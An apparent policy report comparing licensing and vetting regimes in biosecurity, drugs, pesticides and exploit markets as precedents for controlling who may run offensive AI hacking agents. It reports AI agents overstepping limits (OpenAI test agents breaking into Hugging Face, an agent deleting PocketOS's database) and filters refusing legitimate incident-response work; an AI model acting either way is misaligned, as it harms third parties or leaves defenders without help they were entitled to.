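Since July 2026, testing firms have been able to apply to CREST for an accreditation that covers their governance and oversight of AI, with extra requirements for AI-enabled penetration tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten firms to receive it. The accreditation is optional, and it is too new to show whether accredited firms have fewer accidents. But an AI company could use it as evidence that an outside body has looked at how an applicant supervises its agents.

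### Do certified testers have fewer accidents?

No one seems to have published a comparison of accident rates between certified or licensed testers and other testers. Certification may well reduce accidents, since someone who has studied the risks of testing is more likely to think of them, but this is a guess, and so is any estimate of the effect's size.

Comparing the accident rates of certified and uncertified testers would be difficult, because testing firms and their clients both have reasons to keep accidents quiet. Certified testers may also get the more delicate jobs, as CHECK teams do when they test critical infrastructure, so they could have more accidents even if they are more careful.

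Serious accidents are probably rare as well, which means that a study would have to be very large. Suppose uncertified testers have one in every 500 tests and certified testers have one in every 1,000. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, researchers would need records of about 23,500 tests by each group. (These accident rates are invented.)

The NCSC is well placed to collect some of this data. CHECK companies already send it an annual report, and their contracts must allow them to share their test reports with it. The NCSC could at least estimate the accident rate among approved testers by asking every company how many tests it had run and how many had caused unplanned damage. AI companies could ask the same of the firms they give access to, and could also compare the answers with their own logs.

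### Competence as a defence in court

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer when you know you have no authorisation, even if your motives are good. A penetration test is legal because the owner agrees to it. The bakery customer who changes the order number to check for a leak may be committing a crime, even if they then warn the baker. A proposed change to the Act is based on the idea that a court can judge people on what they did, whereas a licence or an exam checks them before they act.

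The CyberUp campaign, which represents people in the security industry who want to reform the Act, has proposed a legal defence for such cases. A court would consider four things:

- whether the benefit of the act outweighed the harm
- whether the person took proportionate steps to limit the risk
- whether they acted in good faith
- whether they were competent to do the work responsibly

In the bakery case, competence would hardly matter, because anyone can change a digit and look at one page. It would matter much more if the customer had told an agent to find every flaw in the site and the agent had crashed the server. The court could ask whether the customer understood what the agent might do, set limits on it and watched it. Expert witnesses and the agent's logs could give the court more specific evidence of the customer's judgement than any exam could.

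One objection is that this favours people with credentials. A certified consultant can show the court a certificate, while a self-taught researcher may have to pay an expert witness to explain why their work was careful. The researcher also can't know in advance whether the court will be convinced, which may deter them from reporting a flaw. Courts could reduce this problem by giving certificates less weight than a record of responsible reports or the precautions taken in the case. Both are also better evidence of care, because the certificates mostly measure the ability to break in.

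The defence would do less for operators whose agents accidentally attack other people's systems. An operator who honestly believes the agent is attacking only their own site probably lacks the knowledge of wrongdoing that the offence requires, though they could still have to pay for the damage. A court can act only after the harm, so a legal defence can't replace an AI company's decision about whom to trust with an agent.

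During the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Lord Holmes proposed a defence to charges under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 for people whose actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest. The proposal did not list competence as a separate condition, and it did not become law. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, but the 1990 Act still had none at that point.

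## Access rules for dangerous laboratory materials

American law requires people who handle anthrax to have suitable education, training or experience. The government checks their criminal and immigration records, but it doesn't test their skill and leaves it almost entirely to their employers to judge. These rules are only a partial precedent for a competence condition. The American rules for farm and household poisons come closer to a real competence test.

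### Who may handle anthrax

Select agents are the germs and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin, that the US government thinks could severely threaten people, animals or crops. They are unrelated to AI agents. The main rules for them are in title 42, part 73 of the federal regulations, available online in the eCFR.

An institution has to register before it can have a select agent. Its certificate covers one physical location, named select agents and specific activities, and lasts up to three years. The institution also has to appoint a Responsible Official, who must be physically present at the site and make sure everyone follows the rules.

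The FBI then searches electronic records on each person who will have access, looking for anything that legally bars them, such as a serious conviction. The check doesn't cover skill. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules, 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. That year the FBI's check barred 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental-health ruling.

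The rules cover skill in a single sentence, which requires everyone with access to have "the appropriate education, training, and/or experience" for the select agent they handle. The eCFR still had this sentence in August 2026, in a section last amended in 2017. The section sets no exam and doesn't define "appropriate", and the "and/or" suggests that a degree without practical experience could be enough. The Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005) shows that Congress had asked for measures to ensure "proper training and appropriate skills". The regulators left most of this to the institutions, though inspectors can check their records.

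Institutions must also train people in safety, security and emergency response before they enter the laboratory, and again every year. They must record how they verified that each person understood the training. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance for Select Agent Regulation Training Requirements* lets them verify this with a test or just a signed statement, though a signature proves little more than that the person attended.

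Stricter rules apply to Tier 1, the select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) introduced a requirement for institutions to assess people before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests looking at where they have lived, their work and criminal history, their degrees and their references. Nearly all of these added checks concern honesty and stability. The guidance mentions technical competency once, as something that professional references should be able to discuss "if relevant".

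These rules have changed little recently. The government revised the list of select agents in January 2025, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* anticipated further changes to the safety and security requirements.

Leaving the judgement to employers makes some sense. A laboratory director knows what the work involves and can watch a new colleague do it, and the skills needed for Ebola virus differ from those needed for a plant disease. But an employer also wants its staff to start work, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's Red Team tier has a similar weakness, because it approves a team and lets the team choose its members.

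The select agent rules are stronger than the AI companies' tiers in one respect, because the government approves the work as well as the people. In 2024 it approved 126 new work objectives and 551 changes to existing ones. This resembles checking a penetration tester's authorisation again for every new target. The government can do this because only 230 institutions are registered. Even so, in 2024 the programme was still dealing with two applications from 2019, one of which the applicant withdrew that year. An AI company with thousands of customers who change targets every week could not review each job this way without automating most of the review.

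### Research with Schedule I drugs

Schedule I is the most restrictive category in American drug law and includes heroin and LSD. For these drugs, the government does assess a researcher's skill, at least formally.

The eCFR requires applicants for research on Schedule I substances to submit a research protocol with their qualifications, a CV and a list of publications. The protocol must also describe the experiment, the amount of the drug and how the researcher will prevent theft. Under the review rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Action on applications for research in Schedule I substances*, the health secretary must determine the applicant's "qualifications and competency" and the merits of the protocol, normally within 21 days. The FDA (2020), the American drug regulator, does this on the secretary's behalf.

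Reviewers can ask whether a particular person is able to do a particular experiment, so their review is a better check than a general certificate. But they don't see the person work, and a long list of publications may mostly reflect the skill of assistants.

The review also takes time. Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) explains that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had to approve every protocol, including those the FDA was already reviewing as part of a drug trial. Some researchers thought this was too burdensome.

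In July 2025, the U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* removed the review for much of this research. It created a faster route for projects that have the FDA's permission for a drug trial, and for projects that the health, defence or veterans' departments run or fund. The researcher sends a notice with the name and amount of the drug, the grant or application number, and evidence that state law allows the work, but doesn't have to include a CV. Someone already registered for research with Schedule I or II drugs can start 30 days later. For anyone else, the DEA has 45 days to register them or begin proceedings to refuse.

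The FDA or the funding department has usually reviewed the research team already, and the faster route relies on that judgement. Congress therefore did not necessarily decide that skill was unimportant. An AI company could also rely on another body's judgement, for example by accepting a British firm's CHECK approval, but only if that body examined the relevant skill.

Under the new law, colleagues of a registered researcher can also work with the drug without registering themselves. The researcher must give the government the colleagues' names and accept responsibility for what they do with the drug. If the government moves to suspend the registration, it can treat a colleague's act "as if the researcher had directly committed the act". This gives the researcher a strong reason to supervise. AI companies could adopt a similar rule by having each team name a skilled person who loses their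 own access if a colleague's agent leaves the permitted scope.

It is unclear how well the faster route works. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* notes that the law requires the attorney general to issue rules to implement it. SSDP, a group that campaigns for more liberal drug policy, complained in its 2026 piece *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* that the promised access had not arrived. The older rule on protocols was still in force in July 2026 and matters for research outside the faster route, such as privately funded laboratory work.

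### Buying synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have the problem closest to OpenAI's, since they have many customers, most of them harmless, and can't see what happens after delivery. They typically use software to compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms, much as a classifier examines a request to an AI model, and also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. If the sequence looks dangerous, staff ask more questions.

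The American government's 2023 guidance for these companies recommends both checks. A customer can support an order with evidence such as an institutional affiliation or a record of publications. Publications are some evidence of skill, but here they are used to show that the customer is a genuine researcher. A skilled amateur working at home might fail a check that a first-week student in a real laboratory could pass.

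The guidance is voluntary. In 2024 the White House tried to give it more force by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised version within 90 days, and the White House missed that deadline.

Screening has also failed in a realistic test. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, using the name of an organisation that did no laboratory work. Thirty-six companies sent the fragments. The researchers were experts, so a test of the customer's skill would not have stopped the orders.

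Stricter rules apply to DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious select agent virus. This material counts as a select agent itself, so the buyer has to be registered. A registered laboratory that transfers a toxin in an amount too small to require registration must document that the recipient has a "legitimate need" for it. The laboratory doesn't have to ask whether the recipient knows how to handle the toxin safely.

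DNA synthesis companies can probably do without a skill test because turning DNA into a live virus takes equipment and practice. A beginner who orders a dangerous sequence usually ends up with a tube of harmless liquid. An AI agent that writes exploits does the skilled work itself, so it removes the barrier that makes weak screening tolerable.

### The pesticide exam

Some pesticides are so dangerous to people or wildlife that American law restricts their use to certified applicators and people they supervise. Part 171 of title 40 of the federal regulations sets minimum standards for certification, and states run most of the certification programs. When the Environmental Protection Agency tightened these rules in 2017, it estimated that there were about a million certified applicators.

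People who apply restricted pesticides commercially must be at least 18 and pass written exams. They show photo identification and take the exams under supervision, without outside help, which would also keep an AI model from taking the exams for them. A core exam covers subjects such as reading labels, calibrating equipment, protecting people and wildlife, and preventing spray drift onto neighbouring land. Applicators then take a further exam for their kind of work, such as treating forests, fumigating soil or spraying from aircraft.

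Candidates pass most hacking exams by breaking in, whereas pesticide applicators have to know what else a chemical could reach, the equivalent of its blast radius. The separate categories for pesticide applicators also address the fact that skill with one kind of system doesn't carry over to another, as Duggan's industrial accidents showed. A similar exam for operators of AI agents could have a core paper on scope, backups and stopping an agent, with additional papers on web applications, company networks and industrial equipment.

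Certification lasts no more than five years. Applicators renew it by passing another exam or completing continuing education. Five years would be far too long for operators of AI agents, given how quickly the agents are improving.

Farmers who use restricted pesticides to grow crops on their own land can qualify through an approved training course instead of the exam, if their state allows it. Uncertified people can apply most of these pesticides under a certified person's direct supervision. They need recent safety training, and the supervisor must give them instructions for each job and make sure they have the label. The supervisor doesn't always have to be on site, but the two must be able to contact each other immediately.

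Being able to phone a supervisor is a reasonable safeguard for someone spraying a field, because they can stop and ask. It would not have protected PocketOS's database, which an AI agent deleted in nine seconds. A rule for AI agents would have to require the supervisor to approve certain actions in advance or to limit what the agent can access.

Passing an exam doesn't make people follow the rules. In March 2015, the pest-control company Terminix treated a holiday flat in the US Virgin Islands with methyl bromide, a restricted pesticide that the EPA had barred from homes in 1984. A family of four staying in the same building became seriously ill. There seems to be no good comparison of accident rates between certified applicators and similar uncertified people, partly because the law bars uncertified people from using these pesticides unsupervised.

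### Accidents in registered laboratories

Institutions must report every release of a select agent, which includes both an escape from the equipment meant to contain it and an exposure of staff at work. The Federal Select Agent Program's figures for 2024 allow a rough comparison between registered laboratories and others:

| | Registered laboratories | Unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Releases reported | 83 | 190 |
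| People who received medical follow-up | 69 | 876 |

None of these people became ill. The registered laboratories had about nine releases for every thousand people with approval.

The difference between the columns is weak evidence of a difference in skill. Among unregistered laboratories that report releases, most test samples from patients or animals. Staff may open a sample on an ordinary bench and discover only later that it contained a select agent. Staff at registered laboratories know what they have and can use suitable cabinets and protective equipment. Many of the people at unregistered laboratories were probably well trained but didn't know what they were handling.

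The programme reports no deaths among laboratory workers from select agents in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. This is a good record, but it leaves out organisms that the rules exempt. In 2009, a University of Chicago scientist died after an infection with an exempt, weakened strain of plague. It is also hard to say how much of the record is due to skill, because the same laboratories have sealed cabinets, filtered air, alarms, medical monitoring and visits from inspectors, who made 196 in 2024.

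Specialists have still made serious mistakes. In 2015, the US Army discovered that its laboratory at Dugway in Utah had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade. The staff thought they had killed the spores with radiation, and their tests missed the ones that survived. As at OpenAI and Anthropic, competent people had relied on containment that didn't work.

The government responded mainly by regulating the procedure. Rules from 2017 require laboratories to validate their method of killing a select agent and to test whether anything survives. The Responsible Official must investigate every failure and review the method each year. A harder exam for staff would probably have helped less, because nobody at Dugway had noticed that the method was unreliable.

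### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent years developing anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland. He died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

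The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters, the worst biological attack in recent American history, came from a man who would have passed almost any test of competence. If the FBI is right, his skill and legitimate access made the crime possible. At the time, the government had not yet begun checking individuals under the present rules, but he had a security clearance. He kept his access to anthrax for several years after the checks began.

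No court tested the case against Ivins. The FBI had traced the spores to a flask in his care, but in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence, though consistent with that origin, could not prove it on its own. In 2014, Congress's auditors also found weaknesses in how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made so much dried powder without anyone noticing. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government later cleared him and paid him millions of dollars to settle a lawsuit.

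These doubts matter a great deal to whether Ivins was guilty, but less to whether a competence test is useful. Whoever sent the letters obtained the bacteria and produced concentrated spores, so a competence test would probably have let them through.

The government has responded to insider threats by watching people's behaviour. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* gives three examples of an insider threat: someone who joins a laboratory in order to steal, someone whom outsiders coerce, and a legitimate researcher who changes after a major event in their life. None of them lacks skill. A one-time check might catch the first but would probably miss the other two, so Tier 1 institutions have to keep assessing staff and ask them to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. AI companies can monitor what an account does, but they know much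 less than a colleague would about the person using it.

### How far the comparison goes

Some of the differences between a dangerous germ and a dangerous AI model make the model harder to control, and others make it easier:

| | Anthrax in a registered laboratory | Model on its developer's servers | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people can use it | In approved rooms | Anywhere they can log in | On any powerful enough computer |
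| How easily it spreads | Someone can grow more, with skill and equipment | The model stays put, but the exploits it writes are easy to copy | Anyone can copy it in minutes or hours |
| Who sees how people use it | Colleagues, and inspectors occasionally | The developer, unless it has agreed not to keep records | Only the user |
| Whether someone can withdraw it | Yes, by going to the site | Yes, at once | No |
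| Whom a mistake usually harms first | The person handling it | The client or a stranger | The client or a stranger |

Physical materials are easier to count than digital ones. A registered laboratory needs permission for each transfer, and the recipient must report any package that is 48 hours late. In 2024, institutions reported nine losses and no thefts, and nearly all the losses were apparently record-keeping errors. But counting vials can miss a theft, because a thief can take a trace of a culture and grow more, leaving a vial that still looks full.

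A developer that runs its own model has better information than a laboratory inspector because it can record every request, and it can cut off a careless user within seconds. This weakens the case for requiring proof of skill beforehand, since the developer can judge some users by what their agents do. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody can check their competence or monitor their requests.

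The last row may matter most for accidents. A scientist who spills a culture is usually the first person at risk, which encourages care regardless of the rules. An operator whose agent breaks into the wrong company may never hear about it. Operators would have to learn from training, or from logs that someone reads, what laboratory workers learn from their own close calls.

Two parts of the select agent rules would still transfer well to AI agents. Institutions must rehearse their emergency plans at least once a year and record what went wrong and how they fixed it. A provider could require customers to practise stopping an agent in the same way. The drill would test the team that will respond, including its newest members, on a skill that none of the hacking exams measure.

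A laboratory with Tier 1 materials must also show that guards or police can arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or build barriers that delay an intruder until they do. For an AI agent, the barrier could be a delay before a deletion takes effect, or a network connection that opens only after someone approves it. If a team needs ten minutes to notice and respond, every irreversible action should take at least ten minutes to complete. The provider can check this by timing a drill, without deciding who counts as an expert.

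## How exploit brokers and attack-tool vendors choose buyers

Exploit brokers buy attack code from the people who find vulnerabilities and resell it, mostly to governments. They were deciding who could have working exploits long before AI agents could write them. Their published rules concern whether the buyer is a government, its country and sometimes its human-rights record, rather than its skill, so those rules are not a precedent for a competence condition. Brokers test only the seller's skill, by withholding full payment until the exploit works.

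### How an exploit changes hands

Brokers mainly deal in zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix. Suppose a researcher finds a way to take over a phone when its owner opens a web page. The researcher sends a broker a short description, and they negotiate a price. The broker then tests the exploit and usually pays in instalments, because a software update could make it worthless.

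Zerodium, an American broker that operated from 2015 to 2025, offered researchers between $2,500 and $2.5 million through its *Exploit Acquisition Program*, depending on how popular and well protected the software was and how reliable and complete the exploit was. Researchers could not sell the exploit to anyone else or tell the software's maker about it, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, built an online platform for testing, pricing and maintaining exploits, where sellers could stay anonymous (Help Net Security's *Crowdfense launches Vulnerability Research Hub for top security researchers*).

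Zerodium's customers paid at least $500,000 a year. A customer with that budget can presumably afford specialists, so the price kept out most beginners without anyone having to assess their skills. AI agents remove this barrier, since runs in AISI's hardest test typically cost a few hundred dollars.

### Which buyers the brokers say they accept

Zerodium's chief executive once said its subscribers were Western government bodies and major corporations, according to PYMNTS's *Zerodium Puts Security Hacks Up For Sale*. Later, Zerodium restricted access to "a very limited number of eligible government institutions" and said it used no resellers. It didn't explain what made an institution eligible.

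Crowdfense also claimed to serve only countries that respect human rights. *UAE* (O'Neill, 2018) reports this claim and points out that the company's own host country has a poor record. Crowdfense's director, Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, told CyberScoop that the company had no way of knowing how customers used its tools. He thought vetting was easier for Crowdfense because its customers ran targeted police operations, not mass surveillance. The company therefore relied on a judgement about each customer's purpose that it could not check afterwards.

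Nationality also matters to the Russian broker Operation Zero, which says it resells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025).

Brokers may privately ask buyers about their skill. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) warns that little is known about the related market for spyware, and brokers have even more reason for secrecy. Personal connections also seem to matter. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash exploit and burn*, found that middlemen with former government ties raise prices in the American and allied market and erode trust between buyers and sellers. People can start trading without a good reputation. KrebsOnSecurity's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* describes a new company, linked to convicted fraudsters, that openly tried to buy researchers' work at a conference.

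A broker has little commercial reason to test a buyer's skill. If a government agency breaks the wrong machine, the agency and the victim suffer the consequences. The broker loses out mainly when a clumsy operator exposes the exploit and the software's maker fixes the flaw.

### What the Hacking Team leak revealed

Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold spyware that let police and intelligence agencies read a target's messages and switch on the microphone. It said it sold only to governments, refused countries on international blacklists and had an outside panel review possible sales. In July 2015, a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of its internal files. They showed that its customers included the FBI and the US Drug Enforcement Administration, but also security agencies in Sudan, Ethiopia, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan.

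Most of these buyers were what they claimed to be, so a check of government status would have worked as intended but would not have prevented abuse. Sudan's intelligence service, for example, agreed to pay €960,000 in 2012, when its government was already notorious for atrocities in Darfur.

The Ethiopian case is the most relevant to operator competence. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had found the company's spyware in attacks on Ethiopian journalists abroad. In the leaked emails, staff complained that the Ethiopian operators had been clumsy and had exposed the software. They discussed a new contract with more training and closer supervision.

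At least one vendor did care about operator competence, but largely to protect its own secrets. Training can increase the harm when the operator's purpose is harmful. In this case, better-trained operators would probably have made fewer mistakes, and the journalists would have been less likely to discover the spying.

### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Peter Williams would have passed almost any test of skill. He worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence agency, from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined a company that became part of Trenchant, which sells exploits to the American government and selected allies and is owned by the defence contractor L3Harris. He became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

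By then he had been stealing from it for more than two years. In its charging document, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice accused him of taking seven trade secrets between April 2022 and June 2025, and an eighth in the summer of 2025, to sell to a buyer in Russia. He pleaded guilty to both counts of theft. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). The court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million, on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day.

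Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports, from the court's statement of the facts, that Williams used the name "John Taylor" and signed a separate contract with the broker for each tool. The first was worth about $240,000 and another $2 million. The broker paid part of the price up front and promised more if the code kept working. Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month. The contracts promised more than $4 million in total, and prosecutors say he collected about $1.3 million of it. It isn't clear whether the broker knew who he was.

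Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams had full access to that network and copied the files to a portable drive. When the company learned in October 2024 that one of its tools had leaked, it put him in charge of the inquiry. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he later told FBI agents how an insider could have stolen the code, describing the same method he had used.

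Public sources don't establish whether he held a security clearance at the time. The Justice Department called his employer a "cleared" contractor, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and a career in signals intelligence normally requires vetting. But the Australian agency wouldn't tell The Nightly whether he still had a clearance. Years of trusted intelligence work, great technical skill and the more than $2.25 million he earned from Trenchant during the thefts did not keep him loyal. He told the court that he had been suffering from burnout, depression and money worries.

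The Williams case shows how much damage one vetted expert can cause, though a single case can't show how often such experts betray their employers, and most presumably never do. It also shows the limits of checking people only once, because the stress Williams described began in 2020, years after he joined the company. An AI provider has some advantage over Trenchant because it can look for unusual use by its most trusted customers and have someone outside the customer's team review the logs.

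### What happens after the first sale

Trenchant could no longer choose who used its code once Williams had sold it. He recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written, and then sold the Russians another tool. The American government sanctioned Operation Zero on the day Williams was sentenced, saying the company had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user" (Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026)). According to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026), the sanctions were the first use of a law against the theft of American intellectual property.

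Another set of exploits passed through at least three groups in a single year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone attack kit with 23 exploits. In February 2025, Google captured parts of the kit that a surveillance company's customer was using. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency.

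The spies had limited the attack to selected iPhone users in one area, while the criminals attacked visitors wherever they were. The criminals were also careless. In one case they deployed a debug version of the kit, which left all the exploits readable and let Google learn the kit's name. The original buyer's competence did not limit what later users did with the kit.

Google doesn't know how the kit spread, though it suspects a market in second-hand exploits. TechCrunch reported that L3Harris had probably built it (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*). Some people have therefore connected the kit to Williams, but *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) treats that link as speculation.

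Exploits that an AI model writes for an approved customer could spread in the same way.

### Cobalt Strike and its unlicensed copies

Security testers use Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool, to imitate an attacker who has already got into a network. They install a small program called Beacon on one machine, use it to send commands and reach other machines, and see whether the defenders notice. A licence costs several thousand dollars per user a year. Fortra, the American company that sells it, vets buyers before a sale. The checks it has described cover who the buyer is and whether export law allows the sale. Training is available but optional.

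Most criminals avoided the vetting by using cracked copies, with the licence check removed. In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, obtained a US court order to disrupt the servers that controlled these copies. Microsoft had linked the ransomware families that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

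Police followed in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. In one week, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. In March 2025, Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

The 80% reduction is a good result for a tool that criminals had been copying for years, but the figure comes from the vendor and covers only the copies it could detect. Attacks may have fallen by less, because criminals can switch to free alternatives such as Sliver. The reduction took years of work by companies, courts and police.

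Criminals have also got past vetting directly. In 2022, the security firm AdvIntel reported that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had set up fake American companies to buy licences for Brute Ratel, a similar tool. A skills test would probably not have stopped them, but asking for proof of clients and business history, as Anthropic does with smaller testing firms, might have.

### Export controls on intrusion software

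In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control exports of tools for building, delivering or commanding "intrusion software", which is software that evades a device's protections to take data or change how the device works. The controls cover a vendor's command system, but they exclude the intrusion software itself, so a lone exploit may not be covered.

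When the United States first proposed its own version in 2015, security companies and researchers objected that it would obstruct ordinary defensive work. In 2017, the Wassenaar countries exempted some sharing of information to report vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. The American rule took effect in March 2022 with a broad exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies make many sales without a licence. Its main limits are:

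| Buyer or use | Can the seller use the exception? |
|---|---|
| A private company in most countries | Yes |
| A government body in a country that raises security or weapons concerns | Usually not |
| A private company in a country such as China | Usually not, with exceptions for banks, insurers, civilian hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies |
| Anyone in a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran or North Korea | No |
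| Any buyer, if the seller knows or has reason to know that the tool will be used without the system owner's permission | No |

The first four rows concern the buyer's country and type. The last concerns authorisation to attack the target, which brokers' public rules rarely mention. But a seller doesn't have to collect the target owner's written permission, so a buyer who lies convincingly can still get the tool.

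None of these limits depends on the operator's skill. A French bank can buy a controlled attack tool under the exception and give it to a trainee. An American company needs a licence to sell the same tool to a Chinese ministry, even if the ministry employs some of the best testers in the world. This is reasonable for rules about national security and human rights, but such rules do little to prevent accidents.

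Their reach is also uncertain in practice. Williams's lawyer argued that Trenchant's tools were commercial products that the company could sell to any customer without government permission. The lawyer was seeking a shorter sentence, so the claim is weak evidence of what the law allows. Still, prosecutors charged Williams with theft, not an export offence.

Governments can also license a vendor too early. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export authorisation in 2015 and withdrew it in 2016, after a leak had made the company's customers public.

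### The Pall Mall code

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code for governments, which 21 governments supported at the time (French Foreign Ministry's *Communiqué conjoint de la France et du Royaume-Uni*). By July 2026, 27 governments supported it. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such tools (Panagiotopoulos, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse*, 2026).

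The code published by the Pall Mall Process (2025) mostly concerns familiar checks. Under the code, export licences should name a specific end user and a lawful purpose, and take account of the risk of repression. Governments also agree to consider know-your-customer rules for the companies that supply them.

Britain and France have since consulted on a second code, for industry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* says the organisers want to define responsible behaviour for the companies and individuals who develop and use these tools. A requirement for trained operators would fit in such a code. But The Record reports criticism that the companies taking part aren't the ones whose sales cause concern, so even a strict code might not reach the worst vendors.

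The existing code is the only one of the rules discussed here that mentions operator competence. Under it, governments should ensure that their staff who deploy hacking tools are "regularly trained on the way these tools function" and on using them responsibly and lawfully. Knowing how a tool works could help prevent accidents, but the code sets no exam or minimum standard and doesn't require vendors to verify the training before a sale.

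The code also treats offensive skill as a risk, and encourages governments to reduce the chance that people will use it irresponsibly after leaving public service. Such measures would have to last a long time, because Williams first wrote to the Russian broker at least five years after he left the Australian agency.

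## Defenders refused access and attackers with other models

In July 2026, safety filters stopped Hugging Face's security staff from using leading commercial AI models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's test agents. According to Hugging Face, the staff had to submit large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the filters blocked these requests because they couldn't tell investigators from attackers. This kind of harm matters for the fourth premise of the case for competence, that requiring skill prevents more harm than it causes by shutting out defenders.

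### What Hugging Face used instead

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the attack data, including the stolen passwords and keys, inside the company. Hugging Face doesn't name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

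Anthropic's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, it had an additional filter that flagged even more routine coding work. Nobody has shown that this filter blocked Hugging Face, and exploit code from a live break-in might well have triggered the older filters too.

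SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, believes no leading AI company offered investigators a verified way around the filters. That seems too strong, since OpenAI had been vetting defenders for less restricted access since February. But defenders need approval before an emergency, because even now Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest access tier within two days, and Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours. Hugging Face recommends that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own machines, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

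The filters examined requests without considering who made them, so a competence condition did not cause this lockout. Such a condition might have helped if Hugging Face's staff had proved their skill in advance and Anthropic had relaxed the filters for them. The case is better evidence of what happens to defenders who lack approval for any reason. Hugging Face coped because it had the hardware and specialists to run a large model itself, but a hospital with one IT worker probably couldn't have done the same.

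### Who the current rules leave out

Independent researchers who specialise in attacking systems can't apply for either company's less restricted tiers, however skilled they are. New testing firms can apply, but a small one may have to show Anthropic recent client work, and it has to win those clients while established competitors already have the better model. A firm can instead show that it has been credited with finding a vulnerability, but the model would have helped it find one.

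A competence condition would most hurt people who learn by practice. Someone who taught themselves to hack may have no certificate, and a beginner can't gain experience directing an offensive agent without access to one. A provider could reduce this problem by letting beginners use the agent only against the provider's own practice machines, where errors would harm nobody else and the provider could watch how beginners handled their mistakes.

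Some defenders lose access because of their nationality. In June 2026, the US government briefly barred every foreign person from using Anthropic's newest models, and American organisations were then the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

### The charge that AI companies pick winners

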